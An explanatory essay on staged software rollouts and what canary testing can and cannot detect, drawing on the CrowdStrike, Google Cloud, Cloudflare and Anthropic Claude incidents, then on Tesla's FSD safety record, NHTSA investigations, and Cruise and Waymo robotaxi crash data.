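The file was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports Microsoft's estimate that the file affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, under 1 percent of the total, and describes serious disruption at hospitals and airlines. Withdrawing the file protected machines that hadn't received it yet, but many others were stuck crashing and restarting. The number of Falcon installations online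 took until 29 July to return to about 99 percent of its earlier level.

This was about the easiest kind of fault for a canary to detect. Machines with the affected version crashed soon after the file arrived, so testing it on a hundred of them for a short time would have been enough. The earlier files had worked, but they were poor evidence about this one because none of them had used the 21st field.

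CrowdStrike had a reason to release files quickly, because while it tests a file, attackers can use the method that file would have blocked. But the trade-off can't have been very close, since CrowdStrike later accepted the delay. Each file now goes to a canary group and then to successively larger rings, with a waiting period after each step, and customers can choose when and where to receive it. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists the extra stages among the changes the company had completed by early August.

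### Google Cloud and the code nobody had triggered

Google used a staged rollout for the code that brought down much of its cloud service on 12 June 2025. Google's incident report, which a customer reprinted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), describes the failure in detail.

On 29 May Google added a feature to Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to its cloud services has permission and is within its quota. The new code went out region by region without trouble. It contained an error, but the faulty code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout.

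Two weeks later, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, someone added a new policy that contained blank fields by mistake. Quotas apply worldwide, so Google's databases copied the policy to every region within seconds. In each region Service Control read the blank fields, ran the faulty code and crashed, then restarted and crashed again.

Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. The feature had a built-in emergency off switch, which engineers finished applying everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions began to recover, but in one of the largest, so many copies of the program restarted together that they overloaded the database they depended on. Full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google's public status page had also gone down, so customers waited about an hour for the first official notice. Some had also lost their own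 monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

None of the enormous number of requests handled during the two weeks of smooth operation exposed the system to this fault. Google's chapter on canaries describes a similar weakness in artificial test traffic, which can run most of a program's code without putting the system into all the states that real use produces.

Google says it would have caught the fault in staging if it had put the feature behind a flag, a switch that lets engineers turn new code on gradually, starting with internal projects. This seems a little too confident. The flag would have helped if someone had tried a policy with blank fields while the feature was on only for those projects, but if the first such policy had come after the feature was on everywhere, the result would have been much the same.

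Google's other remedies are more convincing because they don't depend on anyone foreseeing the trigger. It promised to spread global data in stages, leaving time to notice problems, even where the business wants the data everywhere at once. It also promised to make Service Control "fail open", so requests still go through if a check breaks.

### Cloudflare's two outages and Fail Small

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between many websites and their visitors. On 18 November 2025 its engineers changed the permissions on a database, which then began writing duplicate entries into a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise bots. The file doubled in size, Cloudflare (2025) explained, and the company's systems sent it to machines across the network. The software on those machines couldn't handle the larger file, and visitors to customers' sites saw error pages. The trouble began at 11:20 UTC.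 Most core traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems had recovered by 17:06, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025).

The second outage, on 5 December, began when Cloudflare tried to protect customers from a security flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Engineers gradually released a change that let Cloudflare's firewall inspect larger requests. During the rollout, they noticed that an internal testing tool didn't support the larger size. They didn't need the tool at the time, so they turned it off, using a system that Cloudflare says sends changes to its entire fleet within seconds.

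Turning off the tool looked trivial, but it triggered an error in an older version of Cloudflare's software. For about 25 minutes, the failure affected roughly 28 percent of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles, Converge Digest reported. Cloudflare had released the other change, which looked risky, in stages.

Cloudflare already knew that instant configuration changes were dangerous and was reviewing the system that made them, but only 17 days had passed since the November failure. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* notes that staging every global configuration file is a big job that could take months. The response delay here was the time needed to rebuild the release process, and the company had to keep making changes during the rebuild.

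Cloudflare called the rebuilding "Code Orange: Fail Small". Under the plan InfoQ (2026) described in January, configuration changes would go through the same steps as new software, with health checks along the way and automatic rollback. In *Code Orange* (May 2026), Cloudflare declared the work complete. It had built a tool called Snapstone that packages a configuration change and releases it gradually, and the teams whose products handle customer traffic had adopted this method.

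The programme also changed how machines handle bad data that reaches them. If a machine can't read a new file, it keeps using the last one that worked. If it has no working file, it either blocks traffic or lets it through without the feature, depending on which would do less harm. This protects against faults that a canary has missed, even if the bad data reaches every machine at once.

Cloudflare's engineers had also risked losing access to their repair tools during an outage, because the tools ran on Cloudflare's own network. The company built backup access for 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in April.

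Cloudflare now runs separate copies of Workers, its service for running customers' code, for different groups of customers. It updates free customers first and the most critical groups more slowly, and it started more than 50 such deployments in one week. It plans to extend this pattern to many more systems. Updating in this order limits the damage from a faulty release, but free customers don't represent all customers, so a fault that depends on a feature only large companies use may not appear among them.

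Cloudflare says that if it repeated the November change today, the system would stop it after it had affected at most a small percentage of traffic. That is believable, but it concerns a fault the engineers have already studied. The company is more careful about future changes, saying only that "in most cases" they no longer reach the whole network instantly. Cloudflare also reports a smaller incident on 22 January, while the work was still under way, in which an automated configuration error made a router in Miami announce internet routes by mistake.

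### When the canary is a language model

All these systems failed in ways that computers or their owners could recognise, such as crashes, error pages and missing files. But when a language model gives a worse answer than usual, the server normally records a successful request.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran into this problem in August 2025. The company's report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, describes three overlapping faults. The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers greatly increased the share of misdirected requests, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August.

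About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Because people send many messages, even a 0.8 percent error rate can affect that many users. If the errors were random, someone who sent 45 messages would have about a 30 percent chance of at least one error. In practice, once a wrong server had handled a request, the follow-up messages were likely to go to the same server, so some people got a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

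The second fault, from 25 August, occasionally made the model choose words or characters that should have been very unlikely, so a question in English might get an answer with a few Thai characters in the middle. The third came from new code for choosing the next word, which exposed an old bug in the software that prepares Claude for one type of chip. The bug sometimes excluded the most likely word. A temporary fix from December 2024 had been hiding it, and engineers removed that fix because they believed they had solved the underlying problem. The same prompt could then work once and fail the next time.

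Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, checked answers by hand and released changes to small canary groups first. It concluded that its evaluations didn't capture what users were complaining about, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If Claude writes a bad line of code and then corrects it, the program may still pass its test, even though the user has had a slow and annoying session. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't sent in as feedback, which made the bad answers hard to examine.

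Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. Even when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's server change.

An average can reveal very little here. Suppose, as an invented example, that users give a thumbs-down to 2 percent of normal answers and 4 percent of degraded ones. If 0.8 percent of answers are degraded, the overall thumbs-down rate rises from 2 percent to 2.016 percent. Detecting that increase would take more than 12 million answers by the canary formula. About 800 would be enough if the engineers knew which answers came from the wrong servers and compared those with the rest, but they would first have to suspect the servers.

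Anthropic reversed or fixed the changes during September. *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, has a closing date of 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began. The company promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the systems customers use.

Anthropic had to publish a similar explanation seven months later, in April 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the trouble to three changes to Claude Code and related products, and reports that the servers were working properly.

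The first was a deliberate choice. On 4 March Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning that Claude Code did by default, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits for most tasks. Users thought this was a bad trade, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April, nearly five weeks later. A canary would probably have shown what the internal tests already had. The company learned what its customers thought of the trade from the release itself.

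The second change, on 26 March, was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat at every turn, so Claude kept losing the reasoning behind what it was doing. The bug got past human and AI reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April. A five-minute canary would have missed the bug, which appeared only in sessions that had sat idle for over an hour.

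The third was an instruction, added on 16 April, that told Claude to keep its messages short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3 percent drop, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April. Drops of this size are easy to miss. If a model usually solves 70 percent of the tasks in a 500-task test, chance alone can move its score by a point or two.

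Anthropic now promises that any change that might make Claude less capable will get broader evaluations, a gradual rollout and a "soak period", in which it runs for a while before going further. It also wants more of its staff to use the same version of Claude Code as the public. As in 2025, the company had trouble telling the first complaints from ordinary grumbling, and its own tests didn't initially reproduce the problems. It credits the eventual fixes to users who sent reports through the product's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples.

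## Tesla's driver-assistance beta, 2020 to 2026

Tesla can release and withdraw car software over the air, but restoring the old version doesn't undo a crash. A car's computer may also fail to detect its own mistakes, much as Anthropic's servers recorded bad answers as successful requests.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers, brakes and accelerates on ordinary streets while the driver watches the road and takes over if something goes wrong. Despite its name, it doesn't make the car self-driving. Engineers call this Level 2 automation, and the driver remains responsible throughout. Tesla first released the software as FSD Beta and later renamed it FSD (Supervised), but the driver's job stayed the same. The American road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigates both versions as one system.

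### From a few customers to 1.74 million subscriptions

The beta began with a few selected customers in October 2020. A year later Tesla started admitting other owners based on their Safety Score, a number out of 100 that it calculates from driving habits such as hard braking and following too closely. In November 2021 the beta included only drivers with scores of 99 or 100, according to Teslarati's *NHTSA clarifies Tesla probe on FSD Beta accident*. In late 2022 Tesla dropped the score requirement and opened the beta to everyone in North America who had bought the software.

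By October 2024 about 2.41 million cars had the software, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). The agency's estimate rose to 2.88 million a year later and 3.20 million in March 2026. These estimates include cars whose drivers may not use it. Tesla reported fewer active subscriptions, 1.74 million in the third quarter of 2026. That was 67 percent more than a year earlier, according to Su (2026) in *Tesla speeds up its break with the "old story"*, an article in Chinese on the company's results. More than three quarters of the new cars Tesla delivered in North America that quarter came with a subscription.

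FSD is also available in nine European Union countries, where more than 100,000 users have driven over 160 million kilometres (about 100 million miles) with it. At the American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about one death over that distance, so even a European record with no deaths would prove little about fatal crashes.

### Careful drivers and corrected mistakes

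Tesla had a good reason to start with careful drivers, because they are more likely to correct the software's mistakes before anyone gets hurt. But this also made the early crash record look better than the software deserved. A crash caused by the software happens only if the software makes a dangerous error and the driver fails to correct it in time:

crash rate = rate of dangerous errors × share of those errors that drivers miss

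Suppose, with invented numbers, that once every 1,000 miles the software makes an error that would cause a crash unless the driver intervened. If careful drivers miss one such error in 1,000, they crash once every million miles. If the company then admits ordinary drivers, who miss one in 200, those drivers will crash five times as often, even though the software hasn't changed.

Even a group of very careful drivers had crashes. On 3 November 2021, a Model Y in the beta turned left into the wrong lane in Brea, California, and another car hit it. The owner complained to NHTSA that the car gave a warning only halfway through the turn and resisted attempts to steer it back. Teslarati called this the first report of a crash involving the beta. If the owner's account is right, a high Safety Score was little protection, because the driver had almost no time to react.

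When drivers correct an error in time, they prevent harm but also make the failure harder to see, because nobody has to report a crash that didn't happen. The car can record that the driver took over, but people take over for many reasons, such as avoiding a cyclist or being tired of sitting behind a lorry. To work out how dangerous the moment was, Tesla has to estimate what the car would have done next, and people outside the company usually don't have the recordings.

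Former data labellers, who marked up video from customers' cars to train Tesla's software, told Reuters that they had seen cars nearly hit children and fail to pull over for emergency vehicles. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal repeated these accounts in a June 2026 letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). The accounts suggest that Tesla can have evidence of dangerous errors that never appear in crash statistics, but they don't show how common such errors were, since labellers may mostly see clips that somebody has picked out as interesting.

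The driver's corrections also limit what we can learn from supervised driving about a car with nobody at the wheel, such as Tesla's robotaxis. In the invented example, careful drivers using the software crash once every million miles, but the same software would crash once every 1,000 miles if nobody corrected it.

### Whether drivers keep watching

So far the example has kept drivers' attention constant. Now suppose the software improves and makes a dangerous error only once every 10,000 miles. After weeks without trouble, the careful drivers relax and miss one error in 100 instead of one in 1,000. The crash rate is still one per million miles, because the drivers' reduced attention has offset a tenfold improvement in the software.

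The evidence that this happens in Teslas is suggestive but indirect. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter sent to Tesla in July 2026, discusses nine crashes in poor visibility. The agency thought the drivers may not have known that FSD was performing poorly, or that they were responsible for stepping in. They may have stopped paying attention, or they may have been attentive but received no useful warning. The letter doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

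Tesla's publicity has also made close supervision sound less necessary. When a user asked whether a new version allowed texting while driving, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." He also shared a video of a driver who made espresso on the road, leaned back out of reach of the steering wheel and talked about taking a nap. NHTSA listed 15 such statements and videos and asked Tesla whether they matched what the system could do.

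Musk has argued for looser supervision. According to Teslarati, he told investors that some drivers turned the system off to read their messages and steered with their knees, which he considered much less safe than leaving it on. He may be right about those drivers. If strict monitoring pushes people to switch off the software, they can have more crashes while FSD's own record improves. But looser supervision means accepting that some drivers won't be watching, which weakens the main protection against the software's errors.

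Police in Vacaville, California, arrested a driver who had apparently fallen asleep after drinking while his Tesla drove through busy streets. Someone had noticed him and called the police. One case doesn't establish a trend, but if FSD was on, those miles would count as safe, supervised miles.

Better evidence would come from following the same drivers for months and measuring how often they look away and how quickly they react. NHTSA has asked Tesla to provide any tests of this kind and explain how it chose the participants. It also asked which activities Tesla considers acceptable while FSD is on. Tesla's answers were due in August 2026.

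### Faults that came to light quickly

In October 2021 Tesla released version 10.3 of the beta and withdrew it within about a day. Cars gave false collision warnings, and some braked for no reason. Drivers would easily notice these faults and could connect them with the update they had just installed. Tesla could restore the previous version over the air. This is probably the beta's clearest success at finding a fault. Because the pool of drivers was limited, fewer people encountered it.

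Tesla also filed a recall, which for a software fault means formally notifying NHTSA of the safety defect and sending the cars an update.

In early 2022, after NHTSA objected, Tesla recalled the beta to remove a feature that let cars roll slowly through some junctions with stop signs. More testing by users wouldn't have revealed a fault, because the cars were doing what Tesla had designed them to do.

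Early in 2023 Tesla recalled the beta again because of how it behaved at junctions. For example, cars could drive straight ahead from a turn-only lane. By then everyone in North America who had bought the software could use the beta, so the recall covered many more cars. Tesla again sent out an update, but complaints about similar behaviour appeared in an NHTSA investigation more than two years later. A recall is therefore weak evidence that a company has solved the underlying problem.

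### What companies must report

NHTSA learns about many serious crashes through its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. The order requires companies to report certain crashes if a Level 2 or fully automated system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The agency can then look for patterns across reports that might otherwise stay with separate police forces, insurers and carmakers.

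In 2025 NHTSA relaxed the order. It gave companies more time to report serious crashes and stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes whose only serious result was a towed vehicle. Companies must still report Level 2 crashes that meet another condition, such as an airbag deployment. The change reduced paperwork, but it also removed from the data some less serious crashes that could reveal a problem before somebody dies. It also makes trends harder to interpret, because a fall in reports after the change may be partly due to the new rules.

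The order also doesn't require companies to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have on the road or how far people drive them. If Tesla reported ten crashes one month and twenty the next, the software might have become worse, or its customers might have driven twice as far. According to the Office of Senator Markey, NHTSA describes the order as an early warning system and doesn't intend it for comparing companies' safety records. Cars that run red lights without hitting anything don't appear in the reports.

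The senators also complain that Tesla is the only company that regularly withholds details of its crashes as confidential business information. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, wrote in November that an investigation had identified three more fatal crashes in which Autopilot or FSD was reportedly on, and that this raised new questions about what the public can learn from redacted federal records. (Autopilot is Tesla's older and more basic driver-assistance system.)

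Those details matter because a system can be on during a crash without causing it. In June 2026 a Tesla hit a house near Houston at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police he had been using an automated driving feature, according to Associated Press' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026). Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency, later found that he had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, as Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reported. A count of crashes with automation in use would not distinguish this one from a crash in which the software had steered into the house.

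Crash reports may also arrive late. According to the Associated Press, NHTSA opened an investigation in 2025 into why Tesla apparently hadn't been reporting crashes as promptly as the order required.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. Sun glare, fog and dust can obscure a camera's view of the road, so Tesla added software meant to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. Years later, NHTSA began to suspect that the software was failing to detect these conditions.

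On 18 March 2026 NHTSA published two documents, both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*. One closed the agency's preliminary investigation, PE24031, and the other opened a more detailed one, EA26002. Together with NHTSA's earlier and later papers, they show unusually clearly how long it can take to act on a serious failure in a beta.

| Date | Event | Time since the fatal crash |
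|---|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | A Tesla using FSD has a fatal crash in poor visibility | |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports the crash to NHTSA | 7 months |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts work on an update to the detection software | 7 months |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens its investigation, citing four crashes | nearly 11 months |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA begins the more detailed investigation, citing nine crashes | nearly 28 months |

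Tesla started work on the update a day after it reported the crash and seven months after the crash itself. The dates suggest that the report prompted the work, though NHTSA doesn't say so.

Reporting the fatal crash seven months later didn't necessarily break the rules, because the Standing General Order's deadline starts when a company learns of a crash. But if Tesla didn't know about the crash for most of that time, its large fleet of connected cars was a poor source of information about its worst failures. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying and analysing crashes consistently. The agency believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period, so there may have been more than nine crashes.

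This kind of failure is also easy to miss. If the cameras lose sight of the road and the software doesn't detect the problem, the car may not record it. If the road ahead is empty, the driver may not notice either, and the trip counts as a success. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD gave no visibility warning or gave one only immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes of this type, and in each of them FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

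Tesla's analysis suggested that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. Newsday (2026) put this more strongly, reporting that, according to Tesla, the update would have prevented those three, which still leaves six. NHTSA is concerned about the detection software both before and after the update, and it is examining six more recent incidents that may be related. In March 2026, almost 21 months after Tesla began work on the update, the agency still didn't know when the company had released it or which cars had it. The number of cars equipped with FSD had grown by a third since the investigation began.

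At some point in 2024, Tesla also made its "FSD Degraded" warning less noticeable by changing its colour from red to yellow and removing the chime. Tesla may have had a sensible reason, since drivers who get too many false alarms may start to ignore them, as Google's engineers do with an oversensitive canary. But a quieter warning is also easier to miss when the problem is real. NHTSA asked Tesla for the tests behind the decision, and for any changes since April 2023 that made cars brake less often for false visibility problems. A higher threshold for raising an alarm would normally reduce false alarms but cause the system to miss more real problems.

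The agency also wants to know more about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras. If Tesla's engineers already knew about those limits, Tesla didn't need customers to discover them.

If NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla doesn't issue a recall, a panel will consider whether the agency should force one (Marquette, *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*, 2026). Tesla has since asked for more time to answer some of the agency's questions. In August 2026, NHTSA gave it until 23 September to provide eight answers, including its list of crashes and its account of changes to the software (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

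In one of the statements that NHTSA questioned, Tesla made a direct version of the argument that more users find more failures. It wrote that its cars together drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange situation, "no matter how rare". At that rate the fleet covers about 200 million miles a day and would pass the 275 million miles from the RAND calculation within a day and a half.

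But the figure covers the whole fleet, including cars that people are driving themselves. Those miles can give Tesla useful training video of unusual situations, but they don't directly test how FSD would respond. And the crashes under investigation happened in glare, fog and dust, which NHTSA describes as relatively common driving conditions.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

NHTSA opened another investigation, PE25012, in October 2025, after reports that cars using FSD had broken traffic laws. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, and no deaths. The investigation covers about 2.9 million vehicles.

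Owners' complaints accounted for 44 of the 58 incidents but only three of the 14 crashes. The other 11 crashes came from company reports under the Standing General Order and from the media. Most of the complaints described dangerous driving that hadn't caused a crash, which the order doesn't cover. Many other drivers probably didn't complain to the federal agency, so the 58 incidents are a poor measure of how often FSD breaks the law.

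Many of the complaints involved red lights. Six of the crashes happened after a car entered a junction against a red light, and four of those caused injuries. In some cases the car seems to have stopped correctly and then set off while the light was still red. Several of the incidents occurred at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, so NHTSA and the local authorities thought the fault might be repeatable. Tesla has since acted to address the problem there.

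The Joppa case shows how several users can reveal a pattern that one user would miss. A driver whose car runs a red light once may blame a strange reflection or a faulty signal, but that explanation becomes less likely when it happens repeatedly to different drivers at the same junction. Tesla's action at Joppa does not establish whether the same weakness affects other junctions with a similar layout.

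Other reports described cars that turned into oncoming lanes or crossed double yellow lines. Some drove straight ahead from turn-only lanes, one of the faults behind the 2023 recall. In some cases the driver apparently had little warning or chance to intervene. NHTSA is therefore asking whether FSD sometimes acts too suddenly for anyone to supervise it properly. If so, more attentive drivers would reduce crashes less than the simple crash-rate formula predicts.

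By December the agency had received 62 complaints, four media reports and 14 crash reports, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) to Tesla. The agency asked Tesla how many miles people had driven with FSD on, which would let it calculate rates. It also asked Tesla to find every relevant complaint, report and claim in the company's own records.

Tesla found this slow work because searching for words that people might use to describe a traffic violation returned thousands of unrelated records. In January 2026, employees still had 8,313 records to check by hand and could check about 300 a day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). NHTSA also wanted a detailed account of each incident, and Tesla expected to complete ten of these a week. Tesla said it was also answering two other large requests and had lost about two weeks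 to the holidays.

Tesla did this search for a regulator, so it may have faster ways of finding faults for its own engineers. But the search shows that a company can collect a huge amount of data from its users and still be unable to say promptly how often a particular failure has happened. In March 2026 Tesla got another extension for the crash accounts, with the last due by 17 April, according to a second NHTSA memo of the same title.

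### The dispute over Tesla's safety figures

Tesla has long used crash statistics to argue that its systems make driving safer. In 2021 it reported one crash for every 4.41 million miles with Autopilot on, while the national average was one for every 484,000 miles. Teslarati quoted these figures in its article about the first reported beta crash. At least part of the ninefold difference arose because people used Autopilot mostly on main highways, where crashes are less common per mile. The comparison therefore provided little evidence about the safety of a beta that also handled city streets.

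More recently, the company's finance chief said a car using FSD was "10x safer" than one with a human driver, and the chair of its board repeated the claim. Musk later displayed a chart, based on a revised method, with a figure of 85 percent fewer crashes, which would make FSD about seven times safer.

Reuters examined these claims in May 2026, and Markey and Blumenthal based much of their letter on its findings. Their most serious objection is that Tesla compared different kinds of crash. For its own cars, Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag deployed, but for other cars it used federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a larger group that includes many milder ones. Suppose human drivers have ten tow-away crashes over some distance, and airbags deploy in four of them. If Teslas had the same crashes over the same distance, Tesla would count only four, and its cars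 would appear two and a half times safer. Federal figures for airbag crashes were available, so Tesla could have avoided this problem.

Tesla also compared its cars with the average vehicle on American roads, which is much older. Newer cars of many makes have automatic braking and other features that prevent crashes or make them less severe, so some of the apparent benefit of FSD may come from driving a newer car.

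Another objection is that Tesla's figures leave out some crashes that happen soon after a driver takes over. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was on within the previous five seconds, while NHTSA's reporting window is 30 seconds. A car going 60 miles an hour travels about 150 yards in five seconds and half a mile in 30, so the longer window will include some crashes that FSD had nothing to do with. The shorter window is also reasonable because it catches most last-moment attempts to avoid a crash. But if FSD puts a car in a dangerous position and the driver takes over and crashes six seconds later, Tesla's figures won't include the crash. Publishing the results for both windows would show how much the choice matters.

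The data may also miss some of the worst crashes. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that poor mobile coverage or damage to a car's communication equipment can prevent it from capturing some events. A violent crash is more likely than a mild one to cause such damage. The senators cite safety researcher Philip Koopman's claim that this has happened in several fatal crashes. If Tesla has counted the miles before a crash but not the crash itself, the car appears safe in the statistics.

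Despite these objections, corrected figures might still show that people are less likely to crash with FSD than without it, though probably by less than a factor of seven or ten. Even accurate figures would measure the software and its driver together, so they couldn't show how safe the software would be alone.

A fairer comparison would count the same kinds of crash in Teslas of the same age, on similar roads and in similar weather, with FSD on and off. It would still be imperfect because drivers choose when to use the system and may switch it off when conditions get difficult. In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage since July 2024, broken down by model and by whether FSD, Autopilot or the driver was in control. The agency could begin to make such a comparison with those numbers, but the public can't unless Tesla or NHTSA releases them.

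## Driverless taxis: safety records and fleet-wide failures

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, has nobody at the wheel to correct the software's mistakes, so its crash record measures the software much more directly than Tesla's figures for supervised driving. Cruise, owned by General Motors, expanded quickly in San Francisco in 2023 and lost its permits the same year. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has expanded over six years and publishes its mileage. Tesla began its robotaxi service in 2025 and publishes much less data.

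### Cruise in 2023

Cruise started charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, with a few dozen cars that ran only at night. By the following summer it had about 300 cars there at night and 100 by day. On 10 August 2023 a state commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to carry paying passengers anywhere in the city at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine on an emergency call, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the company to halve its fleet.

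There was already some evidence that Cruise's cars were less safe than Waymo's. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's had crashed more often per mile in San Francisco. But Cruise had reported only about 750,000 driverless miles and Waymo about a million, enough to compare minor crashes but far too few to compare serious ones.

On 2 October a human driver hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The car's software misclassified its collision with her as a side impact and followed its usual rule of pulling over out of traffic. The car dragged the woman underneath it for about 20 feet.

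When Cruise recalled 950 cars in November, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles without a driver by then, so the detection formula gives a 5 to 39 percent chance of at least one such crash. Rapid growth probably exposed the fault sooner. But Cruise may not have needed public deployment to find it, since engineers can put a dummy under a car and check whether the car stays still.

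Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. They played or tried to play the video in meetings with regulators, but bad internet connections interrupted some of the showings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The DMV later said it hadn't seen the footage of the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to NHTSA, and eventually admitted that the report was false and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

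The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later the company stopped driverless service everywhere. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. The car's cameras had recorded the failure clearly enough for people to recognise it from one case. Three weeks passed before the suspension because Cruise kept its cars running and didn't properly inform the regulators, who could have stopped them.

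### Waymo's growth and its crash record

Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. It started small in each city. In Phoenix, its cars drove 74,000 driverless miles in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. Growth has been even faster since then, according to EVMagz's total for June 2025 and Waymo's for June 2026.

| City | Driverless miles by June 2025 | Driverless miles by June 2026 |
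|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.4 million | 92.1 million |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 29.9 million | 82.4 million |
| Los Angeles | 16.5 million | 67.1 million |
| Austin | 3.2 million | 21.1 million |
| Atlanta | not listed | 8.6 million |
| Total | 96 million | 271.3 million |

Nearly two thirds of the mileage comes from the last 12 months. Waymo now gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 11 American cities, according to the industry group NetChoice. The crash comparison covers only five cities, so it leaves out the places where the service is newest.

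For that comparison, Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must send to NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage estimates from the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police.

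Waymo calculates that its cars had about 183 crashes that injured anyone, 82 percent fewer than the approximately 1,024 that human drivers would have had. It calculates that about three crashes caused a serious injury or death, 95 percent fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had. The 95 percent confidence intervals for these reductions, which account only for chance, are roughly 79 to 85 percent for all injury crashes and 85 to 99 percent for serious ones.

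These intervals leave out uncertainty in the human benchmark, which is the less reliable side of the comparison. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, for example, the injury reduction would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, handled unreported crashes differently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving cars between 2021 and 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police after each crash, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. Waymo had 64 such crashes in roughly 50 million driverless miles. Its crash rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers (interval 60 to 75 percent), and its injury crash rate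 was 81 percent lower (interval 68 to 89 percent).

The two studies give very different injury crash rates for human drivers in San Francisco. Waymo estimates 6.71 per million miles and Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27, partly because the latter don't add unreported crashes or give extra weight to the streets where Waymo drives most. Even against the lower benchmark, Waymo's cars had 76 percent fewer injury crashes, compared with the 90 percent that Waymo reports. The benchmark affects the estimated size of the safety benefit, but Waymo's cars probably have fewer injury crashes than human drivers under either one.

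The results were weaker for crashes of all kinds. In San Francisco the IIHS researchers found a reduction of only 35 percent. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was about the same as human drivers', but Waymo had just two crashes there.

### Objections to the benchmark

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues point out that a company can beat this average without being "safe", since a careful driver beats it too. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on existing traffic. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for recent car models. That partly answers the objection that Waymo's cars do well because they are new, which also applies to Tesla's figures.

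Another objection is that an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. Nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes had no passengers. Only about a fifth of the crashes with empty cars involved an injury or left it unclear whether anyone was hurt, compared with almost half of the crashes with passengers. Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle are also down by 82 percent. This is a good answer, though it covers only crashes severe enough to set off an airbag.

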